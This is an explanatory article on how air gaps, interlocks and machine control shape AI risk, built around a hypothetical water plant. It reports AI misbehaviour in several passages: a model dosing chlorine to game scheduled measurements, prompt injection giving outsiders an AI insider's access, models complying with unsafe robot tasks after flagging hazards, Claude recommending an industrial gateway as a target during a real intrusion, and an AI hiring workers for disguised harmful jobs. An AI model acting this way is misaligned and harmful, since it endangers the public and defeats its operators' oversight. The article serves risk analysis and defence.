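# Air gaps, physical access and control of machinery: how they shape the risk of AI systems

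## What are air gaps, physical access controls and actuation?

An AI system produces text, code or data, which can cause physical harm only when it leads to something moving, such as a valve, a robot arm or a pump. *Actuation* is the conversion of a command into a physical change like this. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and the outside. *Physical access control* is any measure that restricts who can touch a system, enter its location or carry something into it, such as a locked cabinet or a guard at the gate. Engineers relied on air gaps and locks long before modern AI, mostly to keep intruders away from computers and machinery. These measures matter for AI because a system's risk depends on what it can reach and move as well as on how capable it is.

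Many AI systems, including most chatbots and coding assistants, are *digital-only*, meaning they don't directly control any machinery. Others connect to *operational technology* (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers industrial controllers, building ventilation, rail systems and electronic door locks. It also covers monitoring systems whose sensors aren't connected to any machine, as long as a person acts on the alarm.

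### One command, from a sentence to a pump

A hypothetical water plant, built from standard parts, uses a small pump to feed chlorine solution into the supply. Its owners have set up a language model to advise on the dose, and the model outputs an instruction to increase the pump's flow from 10 litres an hour to 12.

The instruction is only text until a program wrapped around the model reads it and turns it into a request to another program. The earliest barrier, a *sandbox*, acts at this step. It is a software boundary that restricts what a program can reach while the hardware stays connected. If the sandbox gives the model no route to the plant's control software, the instruction remains text. But because the hardware is still connected, the boundary holds only while the software behind it has no exploitable flaw and nobody has misconfigured it.

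If the sandbox allows the request, it travels from the office network towards the control network. A firewall on that link follows rules that let some traffic through and block the rest. A *data diode* is stricter because its hardware lets data flow in only one direction. If the diode only lets data out of the plant, the model could read every chlorine measurement but could not send the number 12 back in.

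An air gap removes the link altogether, but data can still cross it. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where data is transferred only by hand and under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room. In the water plant, an operator could read the model's advice in the office, walk to the control room and type in 12, and the pump would speed up just as it would if a cable had carried the command. How much safety the gap adds depends on what the operator checks before entering the number.

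On the control network, the request reaches the supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). This system collects readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them. Operators watch it through a screen called a human-machine interface. *Human override*, a person's power to stop, correct or replace a machine's action, usually sits at this point. The operator can reject the 12, restore the 10, or switch to what NIST calls manual mode, in which people control the system completely. Some processes run too fast for people to control this way, which is one reason automatic controllers exist.

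The supervisory system passes the number to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs the pump. The 12 becomes the controller's *set point*, the value it tries to hold. The PLC reads a flow sensor, compares the reading with the set point, calculates a correction and sends a signal to the pump's motor. The motor is the actuator, and its change of speed is the actuation. The sensor then reports the new flow and the loop repeats, with each cycle taking between milliseconds and minutes. The model affects the motor only by changing the set point.

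Physical access control protects this end of the path most directly, since anyone standing at the cabinet may be able to plug in a laptop or work the pump by hand. NIST advises operators to leave the key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is programming them. On many controllers, changing the program then requires someone on site with a key. However, an electronic door lock is itself OT. A badge reader sends the badge number to a door controller, a server approves it, and the controller releases the bolt. The server may run in the cloud, so whoever controls it can open the door remotely.

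The remaining barriers act after the controller has given its command. An *interlock* is a device that blocks an action unless set conditions hold, whatever the controller commands. On the chlorine pump, it might be a switch that cuts power to the motor when no water is flowing through the pipe, so that concentrated chemical cannot build up there. A *safety instrumented system* (SIS) applies the same idea on a larger scale, using separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring a plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. A small waterworks may not have one, since operators mostly install them in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities.

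A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine can be left without causing harm, usually stopped or unpowered. Switching off the chlorine pump prevents an overdose, but people may fall ill if undisinfected water keeps leaving the plant. The safe state therefore requires both a stopped pump and a closed outlet valve.

An *independent protection layer* is a safeguard that still works when the controller and the other safeguards have failed. A chemical tank that holds only one day's supply would qualify as a limit on the total overdose, because software can't pump out more than the tank contains. Whether an SIS qualifies depends on how the plant built it. Engineers historically kept the SIS physically separate and air-gapped from the rest of the control system, but NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device. Linking them gives operators better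 information, but it also creates a path that a fault or an intruder could follow from one to the other.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which ranks a site's computers by their distance from the physical process. Level 0 is the machinery and levels 4 and 5 are the business offices. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives examples of AI use at each level, some established and others only potential.

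| Level | Equipment | In the water plant | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Flow sensor, pump motor | Supplies data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The pump's PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Control server and screen | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
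| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, data archives | Archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | The advisory language model | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of plant and office data, threat detection |

Predictive machine learning, which forecasts or classifies from sensor data, typically works at levels 0 to 3, closest to the machinery. These models tend to be small and narrow. Large language models, the general-purpose models that people worry about most, typically work further away, at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

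The levels also show which barriers can affect which systems. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a level 4 computer cannot connect directly to a device at level 2, 1 or 0. Under that rule, the language model's request would stop at level 3, where a filter or a person could inspect it. A data diode between levels 2 and 3 would shield level 2 and below from problems at higher levels. Neither barrier would restrain a model running inside the PLC, because that model is already on the machinery's side.

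The levels are also becoming less separate. CISA reports that some operational technology (OT) devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to function. A level 1 controller with its own link to a vendor's cloud bypasses every firewall between levels 1 and 5. CISA expects more such devices, including some with AI that modifies the controls, and advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop.

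### Risk, and three sources of harm

CISA uses a definition of risk that combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible event and add up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of event $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity. A barrier can reduce either one. The sandbox and the air gap lower the probability that a bad command reaches the pump. The one-day tank does not change that probability, but it caps the severity.

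Barriers can also be combined. If an interlock fails to act one time in 100, an operator misses a bad dose one time in 100, and the two failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. Whether independence is a fair assumption depends heavily on where the harm comes from.

One source is error. NIST gives the examples of an operator who enters a set point of 100 instead of 10 and an engineer who changes the live system thinking it is the test copy. Worn-out sensors and failed power supplies also count. Among the errors that AI introduces, CISA lists drift, in which a model grows less accurate as conditions depart from its training data, and hallucination, in which it produces a plausible falsehood. Errors occur more or less regardless of where the other safeguards are weak, so multiplying the probabilities is often a reasonable first guess.

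An outside attacker looks for the weak spot and can keep trying. NIST describes adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting, and warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. If the interlock and the operator's screen both depend on one network and one password, an attacker who defeats the interlock will probably defeat the screen too, and the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 back towards 1 in 100.

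Plants like the one in the example already face this threat. CISA has seen a significant increase in attackers targeting PLCs at water and wastewater sites, and wants operators to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. A joint advisory from CISA, the FBI and other agencies adds that attackers now use AI to generate exploitation scripts for Siemens S7 controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). An attacker who reaches the pump's PLC over the internet bypasses the sandbox and the office firewall, because those barriers guard the path from the model to the pump.

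The third source is a model pursuing something its operators did not intend. Suppose the plant gave its model direct control of the pump and trained it to keep the chlorine reading in range. The model might learn to dose heavily just before each scheduled measurement and hardly at all in between. Every command would be well formed and arrive through the approved channel.

Such a model occupies the position that security engineers call an insider. Shirey and NIST both define an insider as an *entity* with authorized access that uses it in a way the grantor did not approve, and neither requires the entity to be human. CISA (2026) raised the same concern when it announced joint guidance on AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It named privilege escalation (gaining more access than anyone granted) and emergent behaviors among their risks. ExecutiveGov's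 *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* shows that the guidance treats privilege and behavior as separate classes of risk. That seems right, because a model with narrow access can still behave badly within it.

The sources can combine. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a maintenance report, and the model then issues the outsider's commands with its own permissions. The attacker gains an insider's access without breaking through any network barrier.

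A barrier built for one of these sources can therefore be nearly useless against another. For example, a rule in the control software that rejects any set point above 20 will always catch the operator's 100. But an attacker who can rewrite the PLC's program can delete the rule, and a misaligned model can do damage with set points the rule allows, such as 19 or 2. An air gap protects well against an attacker on the internet, but does nothing about a typing mistake made inside the plant or a model the owners installed on the inner side of the gap. Approval by an operator catches gross errors from any source, provided the information on the screen is accurate. But an attacker may have falsified the readings, and a model that writes its own justifications has some influence over what the operator believes.

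Interlocks, safety instrumented systems and physical limits come closest to covering all three, because they respond to the state of the plant regardless of who sent the command. They cover only hazards that an engineer foresaw and set a threshold for, and the reliability of a programmable safety system depends on how well its program is protected. The one-day chlorine tank has no program to alter, but it does not prevent a dose that is too low.

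## Does control of machinery make an AI system more dangerous?

Control of machinery nearly always makes a single copy of a model more dangerous. A model that runs the chlorine pump directly can put too much chlorine in a town's water without anyone reading its output, whereas a model that only advises needs an operator to enter the dose. It is less clear whether control of machinery adds risk across all copies together, because a chatbot can give the same bad answer to a million people while a pump controller controls only one pump. Five properties account for most of the difference in risk.

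| Property | Digital-only system | System that actuates |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and people between output and harm | Usually someone who reads the output, believes it and acts on it | Often nobody after the command leaves the model |
| Speed | Text appears in seconds, but harm waits until someone acts | Harm can follow a command within milliseconds, though a large model may take seconds to choose it |
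| Reversibility | Backups can restore files; nothing recalls leaked data | A valve can reopen; nothing undoes a death |
| Energy or hazard under command | None directly | Anything from a vacuum cleaner's motor to a refinery |
| Copies or users | Over a billion users for the largest services | Millions of machines, each confined to one place at a time |

### The argument that actuation is decisive

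Surveys of *embodied AI*, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body, mostly treat actuation as what sets its risks apart. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the control loop. An embodied system acts, senses the result and acts again, so physical forces can amplify a mistake before anyone corrects it. By their reasoning, a perception model can be harmless on a computer but hazardous when connected to actuators. For example, a model that detects an obstacle that isn't there would only display a wrong label on a computer, but in a car it may cause hard braking in traffic.

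Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, accept that "virtual" AI can also cause harm, for example by misinterpreting a goal, but argue that it cannot directly cause harm in the physical world. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, add that people can usually undo a mistake in software, while a robot's mistake is often irreversible.

Together these claims make a strong argument. If no person checks a command before the machine moves, nobody can catch a mistake in advance. If the result also can't be reversed, catching the mistake afterwards is too late for anyone it injured. Protection then has to come from something that acts before or during the motion, such as an interlock.

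Physical control also matters in the most extreme scenario, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, led a team that asked what an AI would need to wipe out humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four requirements: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, so control of machinery would be necessary but not enough on its own.

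### The argument from copies

The opposing argument starts from the fact that copying software costs almost nothing, while someone has to build, deliver and power every machine. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in July that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025. That is about 200 OpenAI users for every industrial robot, and most of those robots do not run a general-purpose model.

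In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that has no body and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei considers its lack of a body the best objection to the idea that it could seize power. He responds that it could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or work through people who never meet whoever is instructing them, but concedes that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

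If this is right, a regulator who watched only robots would miss most of the risk. But the argument depends on machines staying few, slow and local, just as the argument that control of machinery adds danger depends on there being no person to step in and no way to undo the action.

### Testing the premises

Digital-only systems do not always act through a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 *tool calls*, the requests through which a model runs code, sends messages or operates other programs. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, which leaves roughly a quarter with no visible human involvement. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted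 it more often, so they may have been supervising differently rather than less.

These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the company cannot see reviews that happen later in a customer's system. It also cannot always tell whether an action is real. One group of calls involved moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, possibly only in simulation. A supplier may therefore not know whether a given copy of its model is digital-only.

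The claim about whether actions can be undone has better support. Only 0.8% of the sampled calls appeared irreversible, and the typical example was an email to a customer. However, this is a share of actions, not of harm, so one leaked database could matter more than thousands of harmless edits. There is no matching figure for machines, but Dong and colleagues write that robot mistakes are "often" irreversible, and Feng and colleagues write that physical actions "typically" are.

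Many physical actions are easy to reverse. A robot arm can put a cup back, and an operator can return a pump from 12 litres an hour to 10. Nobody can reverse injuries, explosions or toxic releases, and whether a machine can cause them depends mostly on the energy or hazard it controls. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* by comparing a hacked Roomba with a hacked humanoid robot. They recommend giving a robot only the functions its job requires and, in some settings, limiting its speed, range of motion and torque. Speed limits are especially effective because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

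Machines controlled by large models are indeed slow to decide, but this can make them more dangerous. Dong and colleagues approximate the delay before a decision as

$$T \approx N\,(t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{net}})$$

where $N$ is the number of calls to the model and the three times are for the model, its tools and the network. With four calls of four seconds each, the robot acts on a picture that is 16 seconds old. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 22 metres in that time. The motors still move at full speed when the command arrives.

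Many simulators pause the world while the model computes, which hides this problem. Dong and colleagues describe RT-Safe, a test that compares a paused world with a running one. Robots completed a similar share of tasks in both, 91.3% in the paused world and 94.1% in the running one, but collisions rose 12-fold in the running world. The share of runs that succeeded without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

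The slowness may not last either. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports tests of nine general-purpose models on six tasks with physical robot arms. The models could do a variety of things but were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish within a practical number of actions. Performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. Four months is a short period to extrapolate from, but the slowness of machines is a poor basis for a safety rule that has to last for years.

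Each machine is in one place, but the same software can control machines in many places. If a fleet shares one controller, a bad update spreads through it as easily as a bad answer spreads through a chatbot. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They propose, among other remedies, allowing updates only while a robot is at rest and physically wired to an authorized charging station. They still expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

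### Do models behave worse when they control a robot?

Two sets of experiments in 2026 suggest that a model often makes different choices when it controls machinery, contrary to the assumption behind the comparison so far.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same five unsafe tasks and changed only the interface. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner, and another was to put a lithium power bank in a pot of water. When a user asked for written instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18–25% of the time, depending on the type of control. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot's gripper and refused 18% of 612 trials. Failure to recognize the objects does not explain the drop, because refusals stayed at 18% in simulation even when the researchers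 told the models what the objects were. The study's main weakness is that it has only five tasks, each with one wording.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used eleven tasks in which the instruction sounds innocent but the scene makes it dangerous. In one, a person asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Across six models, unsafe actions rose from 14% of episodes in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. All of the increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. The three closed-weight models showed no measurable change (estimated difference −1 percentage point, interval −13 to 8).

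These results conflict, since the models that Sun and colleagues tested were all closed-weight and GPT-6 Astra was in both studies. The gap might be due to the different tasks, or to the different measures, as Sun and colleagues counted refusals while Alt counted unsafe actions. Good behaviour in chat still seems to be weak evidence of good behaviour with a robot. Alt also found that in 73% of unsafe episodes the models had flagged the hazard before acting, so a system that warns of danger may still go ahead. Connecting a model to machinery can therefore raise the probability of a harmful event as well as its severity.

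### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a chatbot gives one piece of bad advice to 1,000,000 users, 1 in 10,000 act on it, and 1 in 100 of those suffer an injury:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = 1 \text{ injury}$$

Now suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 8 hours a day, every day of the year. Each makes one bad motion per 10,000 hours, and a person is within reach 1% of the time:

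$$1{,}000 \times 8 \times 365 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \approx 2.9 \text{ hazardous contacts a year}$$

Not every contact injures someone. If 1 in 10 does, the fleet causes about 0.29 injuries a year, fewer than the single piece of advice. If every contact does, the fleet causes nearly three times as many injuries as the advice. In both cases, the robots cause far more injuries per copy. Even at the lower figure, 0.29 injuries among 1,000 robots is about 290 times the rate of 1 injury among 1,000,000 users.

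The totals depend heavily on scale. Advice that reached 10 million users would cause 10 injuries, and the chatbot might give more than one bad answer a year. The robots' average also doesn't show how contacts cluster. If a faulty update made all 1,000 robots move badly at the same moment, about 10 people would be within reach, which is more than three years' worth of contacts.

Each barrier changes a different factor. The table starts from 2.9 contacts a year and applies one barrier at a time. The effects are again invented.

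| Barrier | Factor it changes | Assumed effect | Contacts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Bad motions per hour | Blocks 1 in 5 bad commands | 2.3 |
| Air gap | Bad motions per hour | Removes the quarter that remote attackers cause | 2.2 |
| Human override | Bad motions that reach a person | Operators stop half in time | 1.5 |
| Locked fence | Time a person is within reach | Falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.29 |
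| Interlock that stops the arm when a person enters | Time a person is within reach of a moving arm | Fails 1 time in 100 | 0.03 |
| Speed and force limits | Injuries per contact | Makes each contact milder | 2.9 |

The air gap's modest result follows from the assumption that attackers cause only a quarter of the bad motions. If attackers caused nearly all of them, the air gap would be one of the strongest barriers in the table. The interlock does best, if its sensor detects the person.

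Few of these barriers would help the chatbot's users. A public chatbot has to reach people, so an air gap would defeat its purpose, and there is no robot to fence off. Its operator could release it to 100,000 users first, which would cut the expected injuries from 1 to 0.1 if someone spots the bad advice before a wider release. A warning that halves the number of users who act on the advice would cut expected injuries from 1 to 0.5. Safety equipment in users' homes, such as a cut-out switch on a heater, would lower the share of people hurt.

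### How the surveys draw the line, and what they measure

Surveys of embodied AI agree that physical harm is the important difference from virtual AI, but they draw the boundary in different places. Feng and colleagues require a closed loop with physical actuation. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, describe something closer to a gradient. Their simplest embodied systems are sensor-only devices, such as face-recognition access controls, and each added capability, from reasoning to planning to movement, gives an attacker more to target. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) emphasizes how tightly decisions are coupled to physical execution. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many risks of embodied AI extend those of virtual AI, which weakens the case for any sharp boundary.

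There is little evidence of actual injuries. Li and colleagues draw on more than 500 papers, but many of these demonstrate attacks on image datasets or in driving simulators, and some study purely digital AI. These papers show that an attack can work, but they don't measure how often attacks hurt people. Feng and colleagues describe three ways a fault in a sensor, control software or training data could lead to a physical accident, which they call illustrative. Perlo and colleagues cite three reports to support the claim that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots were introduced, but give no injury rate or comparison group.

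Benchmarks come closer to measuring harm. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) bases its hazards on accounts of real injuries, which makes them realistic, but it tests whether models recognize danger in generated images and videos. In RoboRisk, a benchmark that Dong and colleagues describe, six leading models controlling a robot arm caused harm in 9% to 77% of tasks. *LEASH* (2026) explains that this includes potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. RoboRisk's designers also chose the tasks for their hazards, and 92 of the 105 took place in simulation.

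A score of 77% therefore does not mean that a robot would injure someone in 77% of ordinary tasks. Dong and colleagues note that few studies measure the physical damage robots do while acting. To turn such scores into injury rates, researchers would need data from working robots on operating hours, unsafe motions, time with people within reach, and injuries per contact.

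## How can an AI system without machinery cause physical harm?

A model that controls no machinery can cause physical harm only through a person who acts on what it writes, a product that someone builds from its calculations, or someone else's equipment that it helps an intruder reach. The company that supplies the model usually owns none of that equipment, so the equipment's owners have to put most of the barriers in place.

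### People who act on what a model writes

The simplest route is advice that someone asked for, like the chlorine dose that the operator typed in at the hypothetical water plant. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), from the security company Kaspersky's industrial team, ICS CERT, reports that industrial firms use AI tools, including large public models, for a growing range of operational technology (OT) tasks. An engineer who trusts a wrong answer can enter it into the machine using their own permissions.

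A model might also talk someone into an action they had not planned. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion with 6,923 online participants. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with either an AI or a person, and rated the proposal again. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers.

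The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

Giving away part of a free pound is very different from opening a valve, because the participants had no professional duty to refuse and nobody could get hurt. The researchers also could not detect the effect when they offered a new donation about 4.5 months later. But a fading effect matters less for physical harm than for an election, because someone has to open the valve only once.

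The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed participants' opinions more, and participants could barely tell whether the claims were true.

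A plant could therefore lower the risk by capping the length of a model's recommendations. Operators should also check the model's advice against their instruments, because how convincing it sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy. Trained operators may be harder to mislead than the public. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test participants on subjects from their own jobs.

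An AI system may be able to pay people to do things it could not persuade them to do. A model with access to money could order parts or hire an electrician online, as companies often do without meeting the people they hire. The electrician would only need to believe the job was ordinary, and whoever directed the work could split a harmful project into jobs that each looked harmless. Amodei's bodiless AI could act this way. The donation experiment is weak evidence for this route, because its participants gave money away rather than earning it by doing a task. A hired worker would also have to get through the site's gate, and might ask what the job is for.

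### Designs and calculations

People build bridges, cars and pressure vessels from calculations, so a wrong number can cause harm long after the computer that produced it is switched off. The clearest precedent, which did not involve AI, is the 2005 malware described in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026). The malware altered engineering programs on infected computers so that they returned slightly wrong results, without sending commands to any machinery. The closest matches SentinelLABS found for the targeted programs were used for crash testing, structural analysis and environmental modelling.

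*What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, from Help Net Security, reports that analysts at the security company Symantec found parts of fast16 that took effect only in simulations of explosions and of highly compressed material. This suggests that the target was nuclear weapons research. Kaspersky ICS CERT thinks fast16 was used in practice, because its developers kept adding support for other versions of the target programs. Its physical effect, if it had one, is unknown. If it was used against a weapons programme, the only result may have been a bomb that would not work. The same kind of error in the simulation of a crash test or a building could injure people years later.

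Safety margins absorb some errors. Suppose a designer makes a steel bracket 50% stronger than the calculated load requires, and the software understates the load by 10%. The bracket is still 35% stronger than it needs to be, since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. Repeated loading is less forgiving, because the life of a welded steel joint falls with roughly the cube of the stress on it. The same 10% error would leave the joint with only

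$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

of the life the designer expected. A part meant to last 20 years would crack after about 15.

SentinelLABS notes that repeating the calculation on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage. But fast16 could spread across a facility's network, so a colleague's computer might well have given the same wrong answer. An AI model that does the calculation itself creates a similar problem without any malware, because another copy of the same model is likely to make the same mistake. Different software, a hand calculation or a physical test is a better check.

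Barriers around machinery do little to prevent harm from a design based on an AI system's faulty calculation. A factory behind an air gap still needs the design, so someone will carry it in. An interlock may not help either if engineers took its threshold from the same calculation.

### Breaking into industrial systems

In January 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the case from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Kaspersky ICS CERT calls it the first documented attempt by AI to reach operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

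The attacker asked Claude to explore the office network and gather information from it, but did not ask it to look for operational technology (OT), according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between plant equipment and office computers and lets authorized users monitor and control the equipment. Without prompting, Claude recognized what the gateway was for, classed it as a high-value target and recommended trying to get in.

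Two rounds of automated login attempts failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had breached the OT network.

The techniques used in the Monterrey case were already public, and a person chose the victim and directed the work throughout. Dragos thinks current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial equipment, and it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

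The AI sped up the attack and changed what the attacker noticed. Claude identified the gateway within hours for someone who had shown no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT). *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from WaterISAC, the US water sector's security information centre, concludes that utilities will have less time to react and face more potential attackers.

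Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, also argues that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve. That may be right, but prevention worked in Monterrey, where the attacker could not guess the password.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to study how far a model could get without a person choosing each target. One range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the range was first completed in May 2026, when a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The same model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.

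These conditions were easier than those at most real plants. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and AISI gave the model its initial access. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Small gains in reliability could still raise that rate quickly. If the seven steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% completion rate would mean that the model succeeded at each step about 84% of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete the range 70% of the time:

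$$0.84^7 \approx 0.30 \qquad 0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

An attacker can also try again if nobody notices the failures. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, three independent attempts would give about a 66% chance of at least one success. AISI expects recent models would do even better with a larger computing budget than it allowed. It is building harder ranges with active defences, which would better show how models perform against a plant whose staff are watching.

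Researchers have also tested AI on a more realistic plant, though with much more human help. In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools failed, Claude found another way to do the same job. But the laboratory supplied the model, the tools and the expertise, so the experiment shows that AI can speed up experts but not that it can replace them.

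### Process knowledge as a barrier

An intruder who reaches a controller still has to know which command would do damage. This requires *process knowledge*, an understanding of how a particular plant works and what would break it. Help Net Security argues that the scarcity of this knowledge has been an unintended safeguard, keeping attacks that damage machinery rare even as attempts have become more common.

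An attack in May 2026 shows what someone with that knowledge can do. An intruder reprogrammed the refrigeration controllers at an Israeli food producer, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. Engineers there expected a mechanical fault when the cold rooms warmed up, but they found that the set points and safety limits were wrong, several valves were in the wrong position, and their passwords no longer worked. The attack destroyed three compressors. The security firm Profero, which handled the response, blames a group that it says the Iranian state directs.

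The intruder used only the controllers' ordinary settings and ran no malware on them. The attack was destructive because the intruder understood refrigeration, including what the compressors could not withstand. Changing the safety limits also removed a layer of protection that existed only in software. The plant's relief valves still opened and vented the carbon dioxide refrigerant, but they could not protect the compressors.

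ZionSiphon, malware that security companies analysed in spring 2026, shows how an attempt to cause physical harm through software can fail. Its author apparently wanted to raise chlorine levels and pressure at Israeli desalination and water treatment plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* judges it a poor attempt to produce malware for operational technology with a language model. The code looks for files and programs that do not exist at real plants, probably because the model guessed their names. An error also stops it before it reaches the harmful part.

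According to Help Net Security, the security company Darktrace, which published the first analysis, thought a working version could have done real damage. Dragos disagrees, because fixing that one error would only expose others. A working version would take months of research into the specific plant, and probably a break-in to collect the information.

Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* reaches a similar conclusion and adds physical reasons. A pump bought to add 2 parts per million of a chemical can't add 1,000, whatever the software commands. Interlocks, water-quality monitors and human operators would also hinder an attack. Dragos and Nozomi Networks make the stronger case because both identify specific code that would not work at a real plant.

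### How much of this knowledge can AI supply?

Large models probably have much of the textbook knowledge needed to damage machinery, such as what liquid refrigerant does to a compressor, because it is in books and manuals. They are less likely to have site knowledge, such as which setting controls which pump at a particular plant. Nozomi Networks points out that manufacturers share no standard for these settings, so an attacker needs the plant's own documents or a look inside its network. Without either, a model can only guess, as the one behind ZionSiphon seems to have done.

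Help Net Security sees the Monterrey attack as a sign that AI is starting to close the gap, because Claude explained the importance of a gateway that the attacker had not known about. This was a real contribution, but it required knowledge of industrial networks, whereas the refrigeration attacker understood the machinery itself. Because the login failed in Monterrey, we don't know whether Claude could have found a damaging command.

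However, Claude read the gateway manufacturer's documentation during the intrusion. The same ability, applied to a plant's own drawings and records, could shorten the months of research that ZionSiphon's author never did. An attacker's knowledge of the site would then depend mainly on whether those documents were kept away from intruders. ZionSiphon provides little evidence about today's best models because it dates from March 2026 or earlier.

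Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to make up for attackers' lack of expertise before long. It reasons that models are gaining industrial knowledge as companies use them for OT work. The pace depends partly on whether AI companies train new models on what their customers type in.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. The chance that an intrusion causes physical damage is approximately

$$P(\text{damage}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{knowledge}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

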